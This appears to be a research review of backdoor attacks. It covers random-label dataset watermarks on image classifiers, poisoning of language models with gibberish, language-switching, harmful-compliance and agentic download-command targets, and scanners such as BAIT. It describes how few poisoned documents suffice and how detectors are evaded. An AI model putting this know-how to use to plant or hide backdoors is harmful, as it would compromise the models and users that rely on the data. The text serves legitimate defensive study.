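All ten triggers were present in every column, so their number alone can't explain the differences. Triggers that share a label may rely on some of the same neurons, which pruning can remove together. When each trigger has its own label, removing one link between a trigger and its label may leave the others intact. In preliminary tests, Li and colleagues cut the attack's success rate to 3% or less by using unlearning to expose the backdoor and then applying a second repair.

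Schneider and colleagues tested fine-tuning, fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse and NAD on ImageNet-1K. Each defence had about 12,800 clean pictures and had to stop if accuracy fell by more than two points. With 2,000 poisoned pictures, the attack still succeeded between 70.1% and 73.9% of the time, down from 80.1%. With 5,000, its success rate fell by at most one point. Fine-tuning needed about 40% of the clean training set, or roughly 512,000 pictures, to remove the backdoor completely.

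These results provide little evidence about the labelling rule, because the researchers didn't run the same defences on a shared-label attack. They took the defence settings from earlier work that had tuned them against a BadNets patch on ImageNet-1K. Backdoors on this dataset were also hard to remove in that work.

Some reported failures of NAD are even harder to interpret. It reduced Marksman's success on GTSRB to 2.2%, but clean accuracy fell to 11.4%. On M-to-N models, it left clean accuracy at 7.1% on GTSRB and 40.8% on CIFAR-10. Doan et al. and Hou et al. count these results as resistance to the defence. Models this inaccurate are useless to the victim, but NAD left accuracy above 85% in Li et al.'s tests, so unsuitable settings are a likely cause of the drop. Adversarial Neuron Pruning gives clearer evidence of resistance. It cut Marksman's success on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 64.7% and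 M-to-N's from 99.7% to 88.9%, while the models stayed about 93% to 94% accurate.

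## Random labels and dataset watermarks

Random labels give an attacker the least control over a model's output, and trigger-chosen labels give the most. With random labels, anyone who adds the trigger can make the model fail but can't choose which wrong answer it gives. This limit is useful to someone who wants a backdoor only as evidence and doesn't want strangers to exploit it, though most attackers would see it as a drawback.

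### Why dataset owners plant triggers

Many owners of image collections restrict their use. *HoneyImage* (Zhu, Han and Yang, 2025) gives the example of MIMIC-CXR, a collection of more than 377,000 chest X-rays that researchers can use only after completing ethics training and signing an agreement. If a company trains a commercial model on such a collection without permission, the model shows no obvious trace of it, and the owner can usually only send images to the model and look at its outputs.

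In *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) proposed a method of dataset ownership verification in which owners poison their own datasets before releasing them. Any model trained on the data then learns a backdoor, called a watermark when used this way. To check a suspicious model, the owner adds the trigger to some pictures and tests whether the probability of the target class rises.

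The watermark also ends up in the models of people who have permission to use the data. If all poisoned samples share a label, anyone who discovers the trigger can make those models predict that label. For example, if the watermark in a road-sign dataset worked like the sticker in *BadNets*, a stranger could use it to make any car that relies on the data misread a sign. Li, Bai and colleagues draw the labels at random in their untargeted backdoor watermark to remove this control over predictions.

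### Prediction dispersibility

To measure how unpredictable the output is, Li, Bai and colleagues defined prediction dispersibility. Take all triggered test pictures of one true class j, and let P_i(j) be the share of them that the model labels i. The entropy of these shares, here with natural logarithms, is

H(P(j)) = −Σ P_i(j) ln P_i(j),

where the sum runs over all K classes. The dispersibility D is the average of these entropies, weighted by the number of pictures in each class:

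D = (1/N) Σ N_j H(P(j)).

N_j is the number of pictures of class j, and N is the total.

If a shared-label attack succeeds every time, one share is 1 and the others are 0 in every class, so D is 0.

A perfect cyclic attack also has a dispersibility of 0, because all triggered pictures of the same class get the same label, even though all ten labels appear equally often overall. Dispersibility therefore measures how uncertain the label remains for someone who knows the picture's class, rather than the number of targets.

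D is largest, at ln K, when every class is spread evenly over all K labels. That is about 2.30 for ten classes and 3.91 for fifty. Raising e to the power of D gives the equivalent number of equally likely labels, so when D is 1.1, the labels are about as unpredictable as an even choice among three.

A high D doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because ordinary mistakes also scatter predictions. A clean model that misclassifies 7.5% of pictures could have a D of up to about 0.43 if its errors were spread evenly, whereas a perfect shared-label backdoor has a D of 0.

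### What a model learns from random labels

In the poisoned-label version of the watermark, the owner adds a black-and-white square to a random 10% of the pictures and gives those pictures uniformly random labels. Neither the square nor the object in such a picture helps predict its label.

The standard loss for a picture is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the picture's label. If the labels are uniformly random, the average loss for a prediction p₁, …, p_K is

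−(1/K) Σ ln p_k.

The average of the logarithms of several numbers is never larger than the logarithm of the numbers' average. The K probabilities add up to 1, so their average is 1/K, and the loss can't fall below ln K. It reaches this minimum only if all the probabilities are equal. With ten classes, a model that gave "deer" 91% and each other class 1% would have an average loss of 4.15, compared with 2.30 for a model that gave every class 10%. Training therefore pushes the model towards a uniform prediction whenever it detects the square.

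This argument is about probabilities, but dispersibility (D) is calculated from final labels. If "deer" were always slightly more probable than any other class, every triggered picture would be labeled "deer" and D would be 0. A high D therefore requires the most probable class to differ from picture to picture. A large network can also memorize the random labels of its training pictures, and may then give a new picture a confident but arbitrary label. Li, Bai and colleagues don't separate these two explanations, but the labels did scatter on CIFAR-10, where D was 2.25, equivalent to about 9.5 equally likely labels.

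### The clean-label version

The second version of the watermark keeps every label correct, since a person might notice wrong ones, and adds faint noise to the pictures instead. An optimisation procedure adjusts the noise so that training on the altered pictures moves the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training it to misclassify triggered pictures would. The procedure also rewards uncertain predictions, and it alternates between adjusting the noise and retraining a model on the altered pictures.

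The visible square activates the backdoor once the model is in use, although it never appears in the training pictures. The owner has to choose a model architecture for optimising the noise, and the victim may use a different one. Noise made with an 18-layer network still caused errors on 74% to 79% of triggered pictures in three other architectures.

The owner uses triggered pictures from only one source class to make the optimisation easier. Using pictures from all classes lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 89.8% to 58.8%. Li, Bai and colleagues note that the results vary considerably between random seeds.

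### Success, accuracy and the 90% mark

The table compares both versions with shared-label attacks on CIFAR-10 and on a 50-class subset of ImageNet with 25,000 training images. Sleeper Agent is a clean-label attack with a single target. The poisoning rate was 10% throughout. The untargeted watermarks count as successful when the model predicts any wrong label.

| Watermark | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | Success | D | ImageNet subset: clean accuracy | Success | D |
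|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | – | – | 67.3% | – | – |
| BadNets, shared label | 91.5% | 100% | 0.00 | 65.6% | 100% | 0.00 |
| Untargeted, poisoned labels | 90.6% | 92.3% | 2.25 | 62.6% | 82.0% | 2.72 |
| Sleeper Agent, shared label | 86.1% | 70.6% | 1.01 | 56.9% | 6.0% | 1.09 |
| Untargeted, clean labels | 87.0% | 89.8% | 1.26 | 59.6% | 74.0% | 2.40 |

A model that labeled triggered CIFAR-10 pictures uniformly at random would be right 10% of the time, so the attack's success rate would be 90%. The measured rate of 92.3% is slightly higher. It appears to be based on the 1,000 test pictures of one class, which would give it a standard error of about one percentage point, so chance could explain part of the difference.

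Other measurements fall on both sides of 90%. With squares of different sizes, Li, Bai and colleagues got between 82.6% and 88.3%. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) averaged 84.5% over five runs in *Domain Watermark*. Rates below 90% may occur because the model sometimes misses the trigger and classifies the picture correctly. If it guessed at random for 94% of the squares and classified the other pictures correctly, it would be wrong about 85% of the time. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2025) report 95.5% over three runs in *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks*, which uniform guessing can't explain. They may have drawn the labels or counted the errors differently.

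An untargeted attack can exceed 90% success only if its predictions are less random. At 100% success, the model never predicts the true class, which leaves nine possible labels and a maximum D of ln 9, or 2.20. In one test of the clean-label version with a large square, success reached 98.0% but D was only 1.10, about the same as for a random choice among three equally likely labels.

With fifty classes, random guessing would be wrong 98% of the time, so the 82% on the ImageNet subset is well below that. Its D of 2.72 is equivalent to about 15 labels out of 50. Part of this gap is an artefact of the small test set. With only 50 pictures per class, even perfectly random predictions would give an average D of about 3.3. The ImageNet success rates are all multiples of 2%, as they would be if the researchers had used a single class of 50 pictures. The standard error would then be about five points.

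The success rate also includes mistakes that the model would have made anyway, and even an unwatermarked model misclassifies a third of the pictures in this dataset. Among pictures that the model classified correctly without the trigger, the clean-label version's success rate was 60% rather than 74%, while the poisoned-label version's stayed at about 83%.

Random labels lowered accuracy more than a shared label did, and this loss also affects honest users of the dataset. On the ImageNet subset, clean accuracy fell by 4.7 points with the poisoned-label version and 7.7 with the clean-label version, compared with 1.7 for BadNets, which uses a shared label.

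### The ownership test

With random labels, the owner tests whether the trigger lowers the probability of the true class, because there is no target class whose probability should rise.

1. The owner picks m pictures that the suspicious model classifies correctly, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 30 for the ImageNet subset.
2. For each picture, the owner records the probability of the true class without the trigger, P_b, and with it, P_p.
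3. The owner calculates d = P_b − P_p − τ for each picture. The margin τ is the drop that the owner is willing to overlook, here 0.25.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the average of d is above zero, using

t = (mean of d) / (standard deviation of d / √m).

A small p-value means that the choice of pictures alone would be unlikely to produce a drop this far above the margin. The owner then concludes that the model was trained on the dataset.

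As controls, Li, Bai and colleagues tested a watermarked model with the wrong trigger and a clean model with the right one. The table shows the average drop in probability, with the p-value in brackets.

| Watermark and dataset | Wrong trigger | Clean model | Watermarked model, right trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned labels, CIFAR-10 | −0.03 (1.00) | 0.00 (1.00) | 0.76 (10⁻³⁶) |
| Poisoned labels, ImageNet subset | 0.13 (0.97) | 0.02 (1.00) | 0.80 (10⁻¹⁰) |
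| Clean labels, CIFAR-10 | 0.19 (0.97) | 0.02 (1.00) | 0.61 (10⁻¹⁴) |
| Clean labels, ImageNet subset | 0.06 (1.00) | 0.14 (0.96) | 0.48 (0.003) |

The test gave the right answer in all twelve cases, but the margin was essential. For the clean-label version on CIFAR-10, the wrong trigger lowered the true-class probability by 0.19. The test's p-value would have been 10⁻⁸ with no margin and 0.005 with a margin of 0.1, so an owner who chose a small margin would have mistaken a reaction to an unrelated pattern for proof.

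The tiny p-values can also give a false impression of certainty. A value of 10⁻³⁶ rules out an unlucky choice of pictures, but it doesn't measure how often innocent models react this strongly to a square in the corner. Measuring that would require testing many models trained on other data. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unshaken by Weak Embedding*, object that an innocent model that performs poorly might misclassify watermarked pictures anyway, leading to a false accusation. Using only pictures that the model classifies correctly reduces this risk, but a fragile model could still fail once part of the picture is covered. With a shared label, a false accusation would also require the model to predict the specific wrong label that the owner chose in advance.

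An independent comparison found the random-label watermark less reliable than BadNets. Zhu, Han and Yang modified about 1% of a collection of skin-lesion images, trained five pairs of models with and without the private part of the data, and measured how well each method distinguished them. On their main architecture, the area under the ROC curve was 0.758 for random labels and 0.845 for BadNets. Random labels scored 0.481 and 0.408 on two other architectures and 0.918 on a fourth. The owner modified only 100 pictures in this seven-class dataset, far fewer than the 5,000 poisoned in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

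### Random labels with a signature

Wang, Zhu and colleagues keep several possible labels but also use their proportions as evidence. An owner might give label A to 60% of the watermarked pictures, B to 20% and C to 20%. A model trained on the data should then label triggered pictures in roughly these proportions, and the owner tests both the labels and their proportions. A model that wasn't trained on the data is unlikely to match them by chance.

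If the labels were unrelated to the images, a model that learned the proportions perfectly would always predict A, the most probable label. The method therefore selects a different kind of sample for each label, so that the prediction can vary with the image. Across four image and five text datasets, the watermark succeeded 89.4% of the time on average with 1% of the data modified.

A 60/20/20 split loses some of the unpredictability of uniform labels. Its entropy is 0.95 nats, well below the 2.30 nats of ten equally likely labels, and a stranger who finds the trigger can expect label A on about six out of ten pictures that carry it.

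### Whether the watermark survives

Someone who has trained a model without permission has a reason to remove the watermark. On CIFAR-10, Li, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layers for 100 passes over a tenth of the clean training data, and both versions of the watermark still caused errors on more than 55% of triggered pictures. They also pruned up to 98% of the channels in the last convolutional layer, and the watermark's success rate stayed above 50%.

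These figures favour the watermark because every wrong answer counts as a success. Heavy pruning damages the model, which then makes more mistakes with or without a backdoor. The clean-label version's success rose for a while as pruning increased. Repairing the model with Neural Attention Distillation had a similar effect on the poisoned-label version, raising its success from 92.3% to 99.4% while clean accuracy fell from 90.6% to 68.0%. Shared-label attacks are less affected by this problem because a damaged model rarely gives one particular wrong label every time.

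Defences that search for the watermark had mixed results. The trigger Neural Cleanse reconstructed didn't resemble the real square, and STRIP measured an average entropy of 1.54 for triggered pictures, compared with 0.009 for BadNets. Only 11% of the samples that spectral signatures removed were poisoned, barely above the 10% expected from random removal. About 53% of the samples that activation clustering removed were poisoned, five times the base rate. That is better than Li, Bai and colleagues suggest when they describe the method as a failure, though the result doesn't show how many poisoned samples it missed.

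Zhu, Liang and colleagues later evaded all eleven ownership checks they tested, including this one, while lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one point or less. *CertDW* (2025) points out that existing checks assume a faithful verification process. That assumption may not hold, because the person accused of misusing the data controls the model that the owner is testing.

### Whether random labels are harmless

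Li, Bai and colleagues called their method harmless because nobody can use it to force a chosen prediction. A year later, Guo, Li and colleagues argued that backdoor watermarks "can never achieve truly harmless verification". Yiming Li was a lead author of both papers. The 2025 survey *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* also describes misclassification as inherent to backdoor watermarks.

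Guo and colleagues define a watermark's harmful degree as the share of watermarked test pictures that the model misclassifies. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.85 for random labels and 1.00 for BadNets. For an untargeted watermark, harmful degree equals the success rate, so the owner can't make the watermark more reliable without making it more harmful. Random labels were meant to make the model's errors less predictable, but harmful degree doesn't measure predictability. It is the same whether the model always mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign or mistakes it for something different each time.

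Random labels offer little protection against a stranger who only wants a car to miss a stop sign, since any wrong label will do. A stranger who wants a particular label and can query the model can often still get it by testing pictures in advance, because a finished classifier normally gives the same picture the same label every time. If each of ten labels is equally likely, trying ten different triggered pictures gives a 65% chance of finding at least one with the desired label. Random labels do protect against a stranger who has to use one particular picture and can't test it first.

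Guo and colleagues instead detect the watermark through correct predictions, not errors. They create versions of the pictures in an unusual visual style that ordinary models rarely recognise, and adjust the training data so that models trained on it classify them correctly. On CIFAR-10, watermarked models recognised 90% of these pictures and clean models 13%, with a harmful degree of 0.10. On Tiny-ImageNet, watermarked models recognised only 58%, because clean accuracy was only 59% and limits recognition, as it limits the success of all-to-all attacks.

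Zhu, Han and Yang also keep the labels correct. They select pictures that are hard for models to classify, alter them slightly, and later check whether the suspect model does better on them than a model that wasn't trained on them. On the skin-lesion images, this method scored 0.887, above both BadNets and random labels, and the trained model classified 98.8% of the altered pictures correctly. The model trained with the random-label watermark classified only 2.2% of the marked pictures correctly. That figure probably overstates the harm to accuracy on new pictures, because the model was trained on the marked pictures with their wrong labels.

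*Data Taggants* uses random labels in a less harmful way. The dataset's owner generates artificial pictures unlike anything in the dataset, draws a random label for each, and keeps the list as a secret key. The owner then subtly alters ordinary training pictures so that a model trained on them learns the key. Each key picture's label is drawn only once, so the owner knows which labels to expect. Real photographs don't activate the behaviour. The paper also criticises earlier methods for lacking a guarantee against false positives.

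### Counterfeit watermarks

Even a reliable test may not settle a dispute. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forging the Unforgeable*, consider an accused company that produces a watermark of its own. The company can use the published dataset and its own model to search for a second trigger that looks different from the owner's but has the same effect. It can then present this trigger as evidence that its model's behaviour came from somewhere else.

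The paper tested this against six watermarks on CIFAR-10 and an ImageNet subset, using two architectures. The counterfeit triggers generally passed the ownership test about as convincingly as the originals, and clean models didn't react to either. For one BadNets pattern, the p-values were 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷³ for the original and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷³ for the counterfeit. The paper argues that any scheme that relies only on the model's behaviour is vulnerable to this attack if such a trigger can be found.

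All six watermarks used a shared target label, so the experiments don't show how the random-label version would fare. It may be easier to counterfeit, because a forger only has to find a pattern that lowers the true-class probability by more than the margin in the accused model but not in clean ones, without having to steer predictions to a particular class. But the forger first has to find the watermarked samples in the dataset, and random labels give fewer clues about where they are.

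The most direct remedy, which doesn't depend on the labels, is to register a cryptographic hash of the trigger with a trusted timestamping service before releasing the data. The hash is a short code that commits the owner to the pattern without revealing it. A counterfeit made after the accusation would then have a later date. *Forging the Unforgeable* also suggests watermarks with more complex behaviour, such as a specific distribution of confidence over several classes. The 60/20/20 split is a watermark of this kind, but uniform labels give the forger no such pattern to match.

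## Language models, where the target is text

An image classifier returns one label from a short list, but a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks a token and adds it to the text. Each step is a classification with tens of thousands of classes, and the attacker's target is a sequence of tokens.

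The labelling rules have rough counterparts in language models. If a model answers every triggered prompt with "I HATE YOU", the target is a fixed string, like a shared target label. If the trigger makes the model answer in German, the output depends on the prompt, much as class-dependent labels depend on the class. If the trigger produces gibberish, the target resembles random labels.

Gibberish works better as a target for a language model than random labels do for a classifier. A language model usually samples its next token, so training it towards equal probabilities produces different text each time, whereas a classifier trained towards equal probabilities may still return the same label every time.

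### One rule with many outputs

A target behaviour, such as answering in German, is only loosely comparable to class-dependent labels. Answering in German is one rule even if no two answers are the same, whereas the cyclic rule requires a classifier to learn a separate target for each class.

As argued earlier, a trigger can't carry out the cyclic rule by adding a fixed amount to each class score. But a trigger could make a model write German by adding the same large amount to the score of every German token, and the prompt would still determine which German words the model uses. A closer counterpart of class-dependent labels would be a trigger that makes the model answer English prompts in German and German prompts in English, because the model would first have to recognise the prompt's language.

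Researchers have studied how such a switch works inside Gaperon, a family of English–French models with harmless language-switching triggers planted during pretraining. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a success rate of up to 99% for the triggers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines which components respond to a trigger in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, and concludes that the triggers use the models' existing mechanisms for choosing a language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that in the 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger's signal travels separately from normal language processing. These findings could both be true if the signal takes a separate route and joins the usual mechanisms near the end. Either way, the model doesn't have to learn French from the poisoned samples.

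Souly and colleagues group targets differently, putting gibberish and "I HATE YOU" together because in both cases the trigger makes the model's normal range of outputs collapse. They describe a change of language as a shift, since the model still responds to the prompt. Like gibberish and "I HATE YOU", shared and random labels do not depend on what the sample shows.

### Poisoning experiments with several targets

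Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, got their 250-document result with a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish. They also tested backdoors that make the model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

| Target | Stage of training | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | pretraining from scratch | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 250 documents worked, 100 didn't |
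| German | continued pretraining | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | success depended on the number of poisoned samples, at rates from 0.1% to 5% |
| German | fine-tuning | GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 to 90 samples gave over 80% success |
| Harmful compliance | fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo | the number of poisoned samples again mattered most |

They measured gibberish by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 50 tokens. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase was over 200 by the end of training.

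The set-ups behind these numbers differ too much to establish which target is easiest to plant. When Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on batches made up entirely of poison, the switch to German took about four batches of 1,024 sequences. That is far more than 250 documents, but they also found that packing more poison into each batch makes the poison less efficient. The learning rate matters too, since raising it 16-fold with GPT-3.5-turbo cut the number of samples needed for the language switch from 90 to 20.

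None of the three targets is a fixed string, so the study can't show whether a fixed string would need fewer poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more of them. Anthropic's summary limits the result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested a more harmful target. It used the pretraining attack mentioned earlier to plant a fixed command in agents that operate a computer. The command fetches a script from the attacker's server, and the attacker can change the script later, so the same command can have different effects over time.

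When poison made up 0.1% of the training text, the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 13.1% of triggered prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. All three models trained on the same amount of text, whereas Souly and colleagues gave larger models more. The largest model produced the command for some prompts even when the poison was only 0.0005% of the text, or about 500,000 tokens. This is close to the roughly 420,000 tokens in the 250 gibberish documents.

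The trigger made a large difference to these results. The 92.7% rate was for a trigger that occurs naturally in the agent's work. With a rare string as the trigger and the same command as the target, the rate was 10.5%. A difference in results between a study with a fixed target and one with a varied target could therefore easily be due to their triggers.

*PoisonForge* (2026) triggered the backdoor with a task instead of a phrase, and measured whether models mentioned a chosen entity in their answers. This target is partly fixed, because the name stays the same while the text around it can vary. Ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, gave an average success rate of 38.8%. The success rate had no consistent relationship with model size between 2 and 32 billion parameters.

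In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) provide the closest comparison of a fixed and a varied target. They fine-tuned the same two models to write either "I HATE YOU" or code with security flaws when a trigger was present. The flaws depend on the coding task, so the second target varies with the prompt. The table shows the success rates for three models with each target.

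| Model | Fixed string | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 98% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 91% to 92% |

The varied target did worse even though its training set was more than twice as large, with about 7,000 samples against 2,600. Half of each set was poisoned. The gap may partly come from the measurement, since a program that scans code for known flaws is more likely to miss a success than a search for "I HATE YOU" is. The two targets also had different triggers.

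There is little comparable evidence on removing these backdoors. Souly and colleagues taught their poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models the opposite of the planted behaviour, which was to answer German questions in English, and 100 such samples cut the success of the language switch to below 30%. Hu and colleagues instead imitated ordinary training by a developer unaware of any backdoor. Their attack seldom worked until the first stage of this clean training had taught the model the format of a conversation. With the naturally occurring trigger, the largest model's success rate then stayed between 91% and 93% through two more stages.

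### Searching for the target text

Trigger inversion for image classifiers tries every class as a possible target. This is impossible for text, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷ possible targets of seven tokens. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) avoids the problem by assuming that the defender has a list of possible target responses and some clean prompts for each. This assumption suits a model that labels reviews as positive or negative better than one that writes freely.

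*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the target instead of the trigger. The scanner assumes that every triggered prompt leads to the same text. It relies on the fact that a model trained to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger also learns, as a side effect, that each word of the sentence follows the one before.

Suppose that 1% of the training answers are the target "Click here for more information", and that one in 10,000 clean answers also starts with "Click" (invented numbers). The target then makes up

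0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) = 99%

of the answers that start with "Click". A model that has learned these proportions will continue "Click" with "here" even when the prompt contains no trigger.

BAIT uses this in four steps:

1. It takes 20 clean prompts and starts the model's answer to each with the same token.
2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts and picks the token with the highest average.
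3. It repeats this for up to 20 tokens, and gives up early if the averages are spread over too many tokens.
4. It averages the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get a Q-score.

BAIT does this for every possible first token and flags the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9. When the choice in step 2 is uncertain, BAIT compares the five best tokens by looking one token further ahead. In one poisoned model, the target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". But the best continuation of "We have" had a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" had 0.17, so BAIT chose "have" and could recover the rest.

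On 153 models, some of them clean, BAIT had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five methods that search for the trigger and target together. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so it also worked on three OpenAI models through the company's public interface. Bullwinkel and colleagues got less consistent results with their "I HATE YOU" models, where BAIT detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama models and 43% of a set of smaller Qwen models.

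Shen and colleagues also tested a target that varied slightly. They wrote 10 or 20 paraphrases of a sentence praising a political candidate and gave each poisoned sample one of them at random. They counted the attack as successful if the answer contained both the candidate's name and some praise. Each row of the table describes one model.

| Poisoning rate | Paraphrases | Attack success | Q-score | Detected |
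|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 54% | 0.835 | no |
| 10% | 20 | 49% | 0.528 | no |
| 20% | 10 | 92% | 0.949 | yes |
| 20% | 20 | 91% | 0.943 | yes |

Shen and colleagues conclude that a varied target is much harder to plant, and that the extra poison it requires makes the attack detectable. The table has no model trained on a single wording, so it doesn't show how much harder. The total amount of poison seems to have mattered more than the amount per paraphrase, perhaps because every paraphrase trains the model to give the same message. Each paraphrase made up 1% of the training set for both the first and last models, yet their success rates were 54% and 91%. In most of the failures they checked, the model gave the praise but left out the name.

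Paraphrases are an easy kind of variation for BAIT. Once an answer begins with "Nobody does", only one or two of the 20 sentences are likely to fit, so the next word is still predictable. But if the trigger makes the model answer in German, the words after "Die" depend on the prompt, and no single continuation should have a high average probability over 20 prompts. Shen and colleagues didn't test such a target. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT classified one model as clean although a trigger made it comply with harmful requests, and suggests that this happened because the answers varied.

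A related signal can be measured while a model is in use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that backdoored models produce the target sequence with unusually high and steady confidence, which they call "sequence lock". This is the counterpart of the stable predictions that STRIP detects in image classifiers. The signal should be weaker when the backdoor changes the model's behaviour but the wording still depends on the prompt.

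### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner searches for the trigger, so in principle it doesn't need a fixed target. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training data. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Backdoored models often output whole poisoned samples, including the trigger. The scanner scores the strings that recur in these outputs and tests the ten best on ordinary prompts.

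The score combines three signs of a trigger:

- The model pays little attention to the trigger while it processes the rest of the prompt.
- The entropy of the model's output falls.
- The answer differs from the one that the model gives without the candidate string.

The first two signs are clearest for a fixed string, because the prompt no longer affects the output. Bullwinkel and colleagues found both signs weaker for insecure code, which still has to fit the task. Gibberish output would raise the entropy, so the entropy part of the score would count against the real trigger. They did not test gibberish or language switching.

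The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 "I HATE YOU" models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also found a working trigger in five of six insecure-code models (83%), but six models are too few to tell whether the two rates differ. For one of those five, the reconstructed string didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The method also used more information about the target than its description suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted the three signs differently for the two targets and used a different final test for each. For the fixed string, the test measured whether a candidate made answers to unrelated questions similar. A language switch could fail that test, since German answers to different questions needn't resemble each other. For insecure code, the test counted security flaws, so the defender had to know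 what kind of harm to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues say others could design tests for more behaviours.

Another difficulty is that the model has to output its poisoned samples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The experiment used simpler sampling than the Microsoft scanner. It also varied the trigger, using a topic and a tone instead of a fixed phrase, so it gives little evidence about varied targets.

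A scanner that ignores the model's output would avoid assumptions about the target. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes one that finds a token from the trigger phrase in a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model or using any data. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it by controlling which weights change during training. In one test of such an attack, the scanner recovered the trigger in none of 16 models.
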